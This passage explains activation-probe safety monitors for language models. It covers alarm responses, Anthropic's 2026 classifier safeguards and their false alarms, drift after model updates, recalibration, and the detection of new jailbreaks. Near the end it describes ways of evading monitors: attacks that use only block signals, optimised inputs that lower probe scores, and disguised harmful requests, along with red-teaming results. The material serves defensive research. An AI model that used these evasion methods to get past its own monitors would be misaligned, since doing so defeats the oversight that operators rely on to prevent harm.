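They began with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained to prefer safe answers. Jailbreaks then succeeded 5.8% of the time. After further training on harmless instructions, which often weakens a model's safety, the rate rose to 50.0%. A probe with its threshold calibrated to a 5% false-positive rate then triggered one of two responses:

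| Response to an alarm | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 10.8% |
| Replace the draft with a refusal | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| Ask the model to rewrite the draft | 4.2% | 12.0% |

Both responses undid the damage with little harm to benign users. Refusal worked consistently across the models they tried, whereas the success of rewriting depended on the model. A model has to recognise what is wrong with its draft before it can repair it, which may be why rewriting did well on this larger model. Steering the activations more strongly, which they tested on models steered this way from the start, was unreliable and sometimes made jailbreaks more successful.

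The experiment does not account for the delay and computation that its monitor would add in deployment. Guan and colleagues scored finished answers, so a service that copied them would have to hold back each answer until it was complete. They also obtained the activations by running every conversation through a separate 32-billion-parameter model, whereas a probe on the monitored model's own activations adds almost no computation. The experiment also did not test jailbreaks adapted to the monitor.

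### Claude's safeguards in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 releases are the most detailed public record of choices about how to respond to an alarm, although the company does not always say whether a safeguard uses activations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, describes probes that watched for three categories of cyber use. "Prohibited" uses, such as developing computer worms, are very rarely benign. "High-risk dual use", such as writing exploits, has some legitimate purposes, and "dual use", such as looking for vulnerabilities, is often legitimate. Anthropic gave the model only to vetted partners who defend important software, and it let flagged exchanges continue so that the partners could do their work. Blocking does much more damage than logging when nearly every user has a good reason to ask for an exploit. For future general releases, Anthropic planned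 to block prohibited uses and most high-risk dual uses.

Claude Fable 5, which followed on June 9, was such a release. The Hacker News (2026) reported that when a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than refusing it, and told the user it had done so. The cyber classifier covered offensive work in general, including exploits, reconnaissance and movement through a network. Other classifiers covered biology and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model.

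Anthropic deliberately accepted many false alarms for Fable 5. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably benign requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch, in effect lowering the threshold for blocking, and argued that this allowed it to offer the model's other abilities widely.

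A later post from Anthropic sets out four categories of cyber use and what the classifiers should do in each:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to known good actors |
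| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow; most blocks are false alarms |

What happens to a flagged request depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Letting through a request for ransomware could do great damage, while blocking one inconveniences almost nobody with a legitimate purpose. Penetration testers have a legitimate purpose, but the text of their requests can't show that they have permission. A penetration-testing request was acceptable from a Mythos Preview partner because Anthropic had already checked who was asking.

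### Complaints about false alarms

The safety margin soon led to flags on harmless messages. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists bug reports about them, including one from a user who wanted help editing a résumé for a job in application security. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, put the rate at about 5% of a typical user's queries. Anthropic's figure is for sessions, which can contain many queries, so 5% of sessions could be far less than 5% of queries.

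The safeguards also interfered with evaluations of the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. On the agent test Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those on which the safeguards handed responses to Opus 4.8, for a combined 22.0%. If the combined figure is a plain average over tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them. Such tests contain more technical work than everyday use does, so a rate above 5% is not surprising.

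Mowshowitz defended the trade-off by arguing that Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 without the safeguards, so the realistic alternative to a model that falls back to Opus 5% of the time is using Opus all of the time. This is a good argument for the average user, who loses little on a few queries and gains on the rest, but it is much weaker for a biologist, whose work may fall almost entirely within the 5%.

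Fable 5 also launched with safeguards against using it to develop rival frontier models, and at first these acted without telling the user. These safeguards drew immediate criticism. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress. Within days Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 records the revision on June 11, and Anthropic describes the new version as a fallback to an Opus model.

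In a statement reproduced on the discussion page *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, ClaudeDevs, an Anthropic account for developers, warned that users can work around a visible safeguard more easily, and that keeping it robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved. But hiding an intervention also has a drawback that the simple calculation above leaves out. Users who don't know about a fallback may rely on a worse answer instead of rephrasing the question or using another tool.

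### Patching and narrowing the safeguards

On June 12 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government placed export controls on them. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got around the safeguards and obtained a list of software vulnerabilities and code showing how to exploit one of them. Before restoring access on July 1, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

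By Anthropic's account, this patch prevented little harm, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. In the formula, B was small for this behaviour, while C rose for every programmer. The stronger arguments for the patch are that a bypass that works on one task may later work on a more harmful one, and that the government was unlikely to lift the controls without a visible fix.

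Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards, by contrast. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked because Anthropic judged that the model could give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) reports that an update cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. The company rewrote the rules that define harmful and permitted content, asked experts to comment on them, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 now handles most questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, by then Opus 5.

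The 85% figure counts all fallbacks, both correct and mistaken, and Anthropic says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. A better classifier and a more permissive policy would each reduce fallbacks, and readers cannot tell how much each contributed without knowing the share of harmful requests caught before and after the change.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, again describes an activation probe. The probe screens all traffic and escalates what it flags to a fine-tuned language model, and the two verdicts together determine whether to block the conversation. This is the same design as the cascade on Sonnet 4.5, with training data weighted towards long agent tasks.

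Opus 5 blocks less than Fable 5. It lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities, which developers routinely do to secure their own software. It still blocks searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities, which is more common among attackers, who often lack the source code. To test the change, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two earlier models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. The Opus 5 safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than the Fable 5 safeguards, while catching nearly the same share of harmful requests.

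This comparison covers both kinds of error, so it is better evidence than the biology figure, although a language model supplied the labels. It still gives no reason to attribute the difference to the probe. Anthropic changed its policy on source code at the same time, and according to the same card, the Fable cyber classifier also applies to Opus 5 apart from that change. Fable 5's cyber safeguards therefore probably included a probe too, but Anthropic's posts about Fable 5 mention only "classifiers", so neither its false alarms nor its successes are reliable evidence about activation monitoring.

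The operator can also reduce false alarms by verifying users. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which removes blocks on work such as vulnerability research. Companies can apply to have the blocks on penetration testing removed as well.

Anthropic widened the safety margin again for the next Fable model, Fable 5.1, because it had become more capable in cybersecurity, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1. Fable 5.1 still allows users to search source code for vulnerabilities, and it produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards trigger more often than those of Opus 5. Each miss does more harm when the model is more capable, so the same formula justifies a higher false-positive rate unless the operator can improve the classifier fast enough to compensate.

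### How many alarms people can review

Human reviewers can consider context that a classifier lacks, but their time is limited. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, escalates and flags them at the same rates as the Claude cascade, and needs five minutes of a reviewer's time per case. Reviewing the 500 flagged exchanges would take a little over five eight-hour shifts, while reviewing the 55,000 that the probe escalates would take 573. People can therefore review the cascade's final output but not everything the probe escalates. Reviewing every case would be just as impractical at the 5% fallback rate that Mowshowitz estimated for Fable 5, so the response has to be automatic.

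The operator can reduce the load by grouping alarms by account. If the 500 flags come from 200 accounts, and each account also takes about five minutes to review, the work falls to about 17 hours. Grouping may also reveal a pattern across ten borderline requests from one person that no single request would show. If there are still too many cases, reviewers should begin with the ones where a mistake would do the most harm, which are not always the ones with the highest scores. A moderately suspicious request about a pathogen may deserve attention before an obvious request for a simple piece of malware.

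An operator who reviews only alarms will find false positives but no misses. To find misses, the operator also has to sample exchanges the system allowed, but a random sample reveals little about rare harms. Suppose reviewers check 299 of the 54,500 escalated exchanges that the second classifier cleared that day and find nothing harmful. They can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cleared exchanges were harmful, but 1% would still be 545 exchanges. Reviewers can find more misses for the same effort by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, as long as the scores rank cases reasonably well.

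A language model can do part of this work. For the Opus 5 comparison, Anthropic had one grade a sample of vulnerability-related traffic that its probes had picked out, and combined the results in a way that protected users' privacy. This scales far better than human review, but the grader may share blind spots with the classifier it is checking, particularly if both follow the same written policy. Having people grade a small part of the same sample would show how far to trust the model's grades. Any such review requires stored conversations. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5 came with a requirement to retain data for 30 days.

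Users also supply labels. ClaudeDevs asked people to report mistaken flags through a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button on the fallback message, or an appeal form for developers. These reports take the operator little effort to collect and come from the cases the classifier gets wrong, but users can only submit them when the safeguard is visible. The operator also needs to check them before training on them, because a person whose harmful request set off the alarm can also report a mistake.

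## How a monitor goes stale

Engineers fit a probe and set its threshold using the requests and the model they have at the time. Afterwards, users start using the service in new ways, attackers find new jailbreaks, and the developer replaces the model. Any of these changes, known as drift, can make the threshold wrong or make the probe worse at ranking unsafe requests above safe ones.

### Which error rates move

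The false-positive rate depends only on the scores of benign requests, the true-positive rate only on those of harmful ones, and the AUROC on both. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, harmful scores have mean 3 and the same spread, and the threshold is 2.33. Four changes then have these effects:

| Change | FPR | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
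| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Benign traffic changes and scores 0.5 higher | 3.4% | 75% | 0.961 |
| New attacks score 1 lower than the old ones | 1.0% | 37% | 0.921 |
| A model update raises every score by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| A model update lowers every score by 0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.983 |

Benign traffic might change because a security firm signs up or users begin to paste in long documents. If the monitor then raises more false alarms, the operator will probably hear complaints. New attacks don't change the false-positive rate, so they cause no complaints.

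Updating the monitored model can change all three measures because it changes the activations for every request. But if the update shifts every score by the same amount, the AUROC does not change.

### A frozen threshold on an updated model

Real updates come close to this last case. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on one version of an open model, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then used the same probes and thresholds on the next version. They ran 18 tests on 16 public updates, all of models with at most 9 billion parameters.

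The first nine tests started from base models. Seven of them each covered a different update, six from a base model to a chat model and one from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. The other two repeated two of those updates on a second dataset. The remaining nine tests covered new releases of chat models and single steps of post-training.

In ten tests the false-positive rate at least doubled, which Shire and Kim call failing closed. In one it fell by more than half, which they call failing open. It stayed between those limits in the other seven. The AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058. Six of the tests show the range:

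| Update | FPR after, relative to before | TPR before | TPR after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
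| OLMo-2-7B, last step of post-training | 1.06 | 83.1% | 83.5% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio of 17.4 is an average over 1,000 random divisions of the benign prompts, so it differs from the ratio of these two rates.) On a million benign requests, that is about 151,000 false alarms instead of about 10,000. The detection rate also doubled, but only because the threshold had become so easy to exceed; the ranking of prompts was no better than before. On XSTest's safe questions with alarming words, the share flagged by a probe at a middle layer of the same model rose from 5.3% to 48.0%.

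The last row shows the more worrying failure. Detection fell by half while false alarms almost disappeared, so an operator who relied only on user feedback would have thought the monitor had improved. A single case is not enough to tell how often updates fail in this direction.

The threshold failed in eight of the first nine tests and three of the second nine. The two groups also used different input formats and partly different data, so the gap can't be attributed to the kind of update. Operators mostly monitor finished chat models, so the second group is the better guide to practice. In two of its three failures, the update had also changed the text placed around the user's prompt, such as the default system message. When Shire and Kim used the last token instead of the average over tokens, and selected the layer again, three of the nine tests changed category, so the same update can break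 one probe but not another.

Small safety updates may be among the riskiest for a monitor. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instructions and, separately, on safety data, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. On a log scale, the probe's false-positive rate was 5.5 to 5.8 times as far from its target after safety training as after general training. At the worst layer, 25 steps of safety training raised the rate to 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for general instructions. Longer training did not increase the damage. Safety training seems to have moved the model's activations for benign prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. Each result comes from a single training run.

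### Mean and spread

Two numbers explain most of the change. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities afterwards. The two-moment model assumes that a benign prompt with the old score s now scores

s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

Suppose the mean score on safe prompts rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, while the threshold stays at 2.33. A safe prompt that used to score 1.6 now scores 0.5 + 1.6 × 1.2 = 2.42 and raises a false alarm, as does every safe prompt that used to score above about 1.52. If the scores are normally distributed, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 6.4%. The shift in the mean alone would have raised it only to 3.4%.

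Shire and Kim recorded their predictions for 63 combinations of update and layer before they had the scores. Their model predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of them, compared with 73.0% for a model that uses only the mean. Many of those rates had hardly changed, which made them easy to predict. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the two models were that accurate in 77.3% and 40.9% of cases, respectively.

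The model takes its new mean and spread from the same prompts whose false-positive rate it then calculates, so it can explain a past change but can't forecast the effect of the next update.

### Checks after an update

An operator can turn the same idea into a check that needs no new labels. It requires a stored set of benign prompts, which the operator runs through the updated model. The estimated-rate check then computes

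G = Q((T − μ₁) / σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀) / σ₀)

where T is the threshold and Q(z) is the share of a normal distribution above z. In the example G is 6.4% / 1.0% = 6.4. The check reports a problem if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first group. About two-thirds were damaged, meaning that the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved:

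| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or more, or below 0.70 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Count of stored benign prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 45.7% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any difference between the old and new score distributions. It detects nearly all the damage but also raises an alarm in almost half of the harmless cases, because scores can shift without many of them crossing the threshold.

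Counting works about as well as the estimate and is easier to explain. But with 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, it relies on only about ten of them. The estimate uses all 1,000 scores but assumes their upper tail is roughly normal. When Shire and Kim shifted scores artificially, the estimate wrongly flagged 43% of the undamaged cases. An operator with many thousands of stored prompts can use counting instead.

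### When the ranking gets worse

The AUROC rule in the table comes from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, in which Duan (2026) tests whether a frozen probe still separates the two groups. Duan trained linear probes for four tasks on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them after up to 12 kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases. After fine-tuning, the AUROC fell that far in 43% to 54% of cases and ended below 0.70 in about one case in seven.

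The frequency of large drops depended heavily on the task. Over all updates, they occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes requests and 8% for a probe trained on XSTest. At a 1% false-positive rate on each version of the model, Duan found a median loss in detection of 10 percentage points for harmfulness and nearly 12 for high-stakes requests. A new threshold cannot recover these losses, because the comparison already holds the false-positive rate at 1%.

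In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found that standard probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost about 8 to 10 points of AUROC after the model was fine-tuned to refuse. Quantisation alone had no comparable effect.

These results are hard to reconcile with the tiny AUROC changes in the 18 public updates, and Shire and Kim say they cannot explain the difference. The choice of tokens and layers may explain part of it. Duan used the last token of the prompt at six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim averaged over tokens at the layer that had worked best. When Shire and Kim tested the last token, one update lowered the AUROC by 0.048. Tsatsos's probes, which averaged over eight tokens, lost almost no AUROC when carried over to successor models.

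The studies measure different failures. Duan reports no false-positive rate at a frozen threshold, so the good results for quantisation don't show that an old threshold is safe to keep on a quantised model.

When a probe's AUROC drops after a model update, the activations may still contain the information it needs. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Retraining requires labels, but another repair, called realignment, does not. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones. The old probe then scores the mapped activations. Realignment repaired all 111 stale cases in Duan's test, which counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. For harmfulness, it exceeded this standard, bringing AUROCs to between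 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 originally.

Realignment does not reliably repair the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on three groups of nine updates or fine-tuned models. The false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a flexible linear map, and in 13 with a map limited mainly to rotation. An operator who realigns a probe must therefore still reset its threshold. Realignment also needs the old model's activations, so the operator should save them before switching that model off.

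Bakker and Louizos try to avoid the problem by describing each activation relative to a set of anchor examples and training the probe on that description. On Qwen2.5-7B, this kept the average drop in AUROC to between 0.1 and 1.2 points.

An operator with many monitors may not be able to test them all at once. Duan trained a model to predict which monitors an update will damage, using only information available beforehand. When only 30% of cases could be checked, following the model's ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops in performance than a simpler lookup table did. An operator with a single probe has little reason to predict damage, because testing the probe on a thousand stored prompts takes little work.

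### Recalibration on stored prompts

If the update has preserved the ranking, the operator can recalibrate without changing the probe, by running the stored benign prompts through the updated model and setting the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed. In the nine tests that started from base models, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

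Recalibration does not always restore the old detection rate. In the worst Mistral test, the probe detected 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update. After the update, it detected 79.1% with the frozen threshold and 35.1% once Shire and Kim had recalibrated. In most of the other tests, the detection rate after recalibration was close to the original or above it.

Individual recalibrations also vary around these averages. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, the true rate typically misses the target by about 0.3 percentage points in either direction. An operator who needs a guarantee can recompute the certified order statistic on the new scores. The operator must keep the prompts themselves, because old scores and activations are no use with a new model. The stored prompts must also be replaced as benign traffic changes.

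A monitor can also be recalibrated on live traffic, by choosing the threshold that flags the same share of requests as before, but this works only while the share of harmful requests stays constant. When Shire and Kim let that share rise from 1% to 5% during the update, the extra attacks pushed the threshold up, and detection on one dataset fell from around 40% to just over 20%.

A stored set avoids this problem but needs protection from tampering. The new threshold depends on the few highest scores in the set, so someone who can alter a small part of it can raise the threshold far above its proper level. When Shire and Kim corrupted 1% of a set of 1,000 prompts, the recalibrated monitors caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts. They also raised hardly any false alarms, so user complaints would not have revealed the failure. The operator should restrict who can edit the set, keep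 a verified copy, and test each new threshold on known harmful prompts before using it.

### Charting the alarm rate

Between updates, an operator can follow the whole service with a Shewhart chart of the daily alarm rate. If the normal rate is p and the service handles n requests a day, the usual three-sigma limits are

p ± 3 √( p(1 − p) / n )

With a normal alarm rate of 0.05%, a monitor averages 500 alarms a day at 1,000,000 requests a day, and the limits are about 433 and 567 alarms, or 0.043% and 0.057%.

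The formula assumes that requests are independent, but one persistent user can set off several alarms. If alarms arrive in groups of five, the limits widen to about 350 and 650. Estimating the spread from the daily totals of normal weeks is safer. The chart is also of little use to a small service. With 10,000 requests a day, the average is five alarms and the lower limit is below zero, so the daily count would not cross it even if the monitor stopped working.

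A steady alarm rate is weak evidence that the monitor works, because most alarms are false when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of the million daily requests are harmful. All of the following days stay within the limits of 433 and 567:

| Day | True alarms | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with 90% of harmful requests caught | 90 | 410 | 500 |
| Detection falls to 30% | 30 | 410 | 440 |
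| Detection falls to 45% and the FPR rises by a tenth | 45 | 451 | 496 |
| 1,000 extra attacks of a new kind, 5% of them caught | 140 | 410 | 550 |

On the last day, the monitor misses 960 harmful requests, but the chart shows nothing unusual. A rise above the upper limit is also ambiguous because, as Shire and Kim note, the alarm rate alone cannot distinguish a change in the false-positive rate from a change in the share of harmful requests.

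An operator can measure detection directly by running a set of labelled harmful prompts through the monitor after every update. This would have immediately revealed the fall in detection from 73.8% to 36.5% in the Mistral test. It can also reveal a drop confined to one category of harm. In an experiment with deliberately manipulated updates, Shire and Kim found three that lowered detection for one category, and neither the AUROC rule nor the estimated-rate check flagged the drop. Testing with 47 to 99 labelled prompts per category caught all three. However, they designed this test after seeing the attack's results, and nobody tried to evade it.

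A small set of prompts gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. With 47 prompts and a true rate of 70%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. Rerunning the same prompts also gives the same results until the model, probe or threshold changes, so it can't show whether the monitor detects new attacks.

The operator needs labels from current traffic to do that. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) point out that operators cannot tell from a drift alarm what to do next. Their system, built for machine learning in general, labels a small random sample of recent cases and computes an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is acceptable, the system makes corrections that take few resources, such as recalibration. Otherwise it hands cases to a fallback, then retrains the model or restores an earlier version.

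In tests that included medical images and a synthetic stream, the system almost never exceeded the permitted error rate. A random sample can bound a safety monitor's false-positive rate in this way, but like human review, it reveals little about rare misses.

### Finding new kinds of attack

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a detector gets worse as attacks change. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. They estimated the daily popularity of most of the jailbreaks from votes on a public website. They trained a text classifier on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

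Retraining the classifier each week on new prompts it had labelled itself raised detection over the whole period from 95.8% to 99.7%, at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Detection was as high as with human labels. The jailbreaks changed slowly enough that each week's classifier could detect most of the following week's jailbreaks.

This result may not carry over to probes. Piet and colleagues also trained a small classifier on top of a frozen language model, which is much closer to a probe. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 96.4% of jailbreaks without retraining, 99.9% when retrained on weekly human labels, and only 95.6% when retrained on its own labels. An attack the classifier misses goes into the next training set as a benign example, which can reinforce the mistake. The comparison comes from a single run, but it is a reason to have people label at least some of the new data.

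A detector that labels its own data also can't learn about an attack it doesn't recognise. To catch such attacks, Piet and colleagues added a check that takes exchanges in which the model gave a harmful answer and tests whether the prompt's wording also makes a model answer other harmful questions. On two kinds of automated attack absent from the training data, the check caught 51% and 79% of the successful attempts, while the retrained classifier caught 10% and 14%. The check takes too much computation to run on all traffic. It also wrongly flagged about 1% of benign prompts, so its results are better suited to review by human analysts than to automatic blocking.

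Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look for new attacks in the monitored model's activations. Their method asks whether any known attack method could have produced the recent prompts. For each known method k, it measures how far a new prompt's activation lies from that method's typical activations and compares the distance with those of n stored prompts:

pₖ = (1 + number of stored prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1)

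A small pₖ means the prompt would be unusual for method k. For each known method, the system averages −log pₖ over the last ten prompts, then keeps the lowest average. It raises an alarm when this value stays above a limit for three prompts in a row.

Suppose there are two known attack methods and the limit is 2. If the prompts come from the first method, the average for that method will be near 1, while the average for the second might be 4. The lowest average is below the limit, so there is no alarm. If a new method gives averages of 3 and 4, the lowest is above the limit and the alarm goes off. Because the alarm depends on the lowest average, attackers can switch between known methods without setting it off, except occasionally just after a switch.

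Qian and colleagues tested this with eleven attack methods, treating each in turn as unknown. The ten-prompt version detected 45.8% of the new methods, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole history, like a CUSUM, detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method. New methods whose activations resembled those of a known one were the hardest to detect. Missing these may matter less, since a probe trained on the known method is more likely to catch them.

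They then replayed recorded attacks against two existing jailbreak detectors. Once the system had raised an alarm, it sent every later prompt in the stream for stricter review. The detectors alone caught 30% to 40% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. The added review raised this by 7 to 10 percentage points, assuming that it stops every attack it receives.

The streams in these tests contained only attack prompts. A deployed service receives mostly benign prompts, which also might not resemble any known attack, so an operator would first have to select suspicious requests, for instance those that a cascade's first stage escalates. This selection would miss any attack new enough to get a low score at that stage. Piet and colleagues' behaviour check is more likely to find such an attack, because it starts from harmful answers and does not depend on the probe.

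## Testing against people who adapt to the monitor

Typos, unfamiliar datasets and model updates make a monitor fail by accident, but an adaptive adversary deliberately looks for failures, changes the attack in response to the monitor, and reuses whatever works. Computer Weekly reported that the UK's AI Security Institute got past every system it tested, but that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (one technique that works on most of the harmful requests in a field) rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. Since determined testers usually get through eventually, the useful measurements are how often attacks succeed, how much effort they take and how much harm they make possible.

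### What the attacker can see

The results of any test depend on the attacker's access to the system:

| Access | What the attacker learns | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | The model's replies, but not whether an alarm went off | A monitor that silently logs cases for review |
| Alarms | Also whether each request raised an alarm | A service that blocks requests or openly passes them to a weaker model |
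| Weights | The monitored model's activations for any text | A company that hosts an open model |

An operator who blocks flagged requests can't keep attackers at the first level, because each block reveals that the monitor raised an alarm. That information can be enough for an attack to succeed. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues) reports an automated attack that used only whether each request was flagged, not any scores. It produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and got past GPT-5's input classifier. These results are for whole safeguard systems and don't isolate activation probes.

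Someone who holds the weights can compute activations and train their own probe. It will probably find a direction close to the operator's, so keeping the probe secret gives limited protection when the model is public. This attacker may still be unable to see the deployed monitor's alarms. An attacker who also has the operator's probe can compute the exact score. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) showed that optimised inputs can lower activation monitors' scores while the harmful behaviour remains.

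### Why old jailbreaks are a poor test

Many developers test a monitor on a fixed collection of known jailbreaks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) argues that this is a flawed way to evaluate a defence, and that the test should use attackers who adapt their strategy to the defence. People wrote the known jailbreaks to get past something else, often just the model's refusal training, and engineers may have trained or tuned the monitor on similar examples. A fixed test also reports an average over many attacks, while a real attacker will keep using whichever one works.

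Adaptive testing is hard to do well, as earlier research on adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a classifier go wrong) showed. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past 13 published defences whose developers had already tried to test them against adaptive attacks. A developer's failure to break their own monitor is therefore weak evidence that it is robust.

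The Gemini study shows how far the two kinds of test can diverge. Kramár and colleagues tested their monitors on plain requests for help with cyberattacks, on the same kind of request combined with publicly known jailbreaks, and on 431 prompts that a language model had generated to disguise such requests. The table gives the share that each monitor missed:

| Monitor | Plain requests | Known jailbreaks | Adaptive test |
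|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 9.74% | 11.28% | 27.61% |
| Linear probe, EMA with maximum | 11.37% | 2.95% | 14.15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% |

The selected probe missed fewer of the known jailbreaks than of the plain requests, perhaps because well-known jailbreaks have conspicuous wording. A developer who ran only that test would have concluded that jailbreaks posed little threat to the probe. On the adaptive test, its miss rate was nearly 18 times as high as on the known jailbreaks. The difference is too large to be due to chance, since the standard error on 431 prompts is about 2.4 percentage points.

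The threshold also affects the miss rate. With the study's earlier weighting, which put less emphasis on misses, the selected probe missed 69.61% of the adaptive prompts. The EMA probe missed the fewest, but it also raised many false alarms on harmless security conversations.

Disguising a request might remove its harmful meaning, and the monitor would then be right not to flag it. An automatic grader therefore compared the model's answer to the disguised request with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. An attack counted as successful only if it got past the monitor and the answer was at least as harmful as that baseline.

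The test was only mildly adaptive, because in the final version the attacking model made a single attempt at each request. In earlier experiments, Kramár and colleagues let the model see whether it had got past the monitor and try again, for up to ten rounds. This did no better than ten separate first attempts, but ten separate attempts can do much better than one, because each is another chance to get past the monitor.

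The best version of the attacking model succeeded on its first attempt 26% of the time. If every request had that chance, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 95% of the time. The true figure is lower because some requests are much harder to disguise than others, but the miss rate per attempt still understates how often someone who keeps trying will succeed.

Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the probes on Gemini, conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. They cite Nasr and colleagues for the view that doing so is extremely challenging, if not impossible. They still argue for deploying probes, because probes take little compute to run and can catch people who make less effort.

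### Red-teaming four Claude systems

Red-teaming means paying or asking people to attack a system so that its developer can find the weaknesses before real attackers do. Cunningham and colleagues report the largest red-teaming test of a system that includes an activation probe. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

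| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
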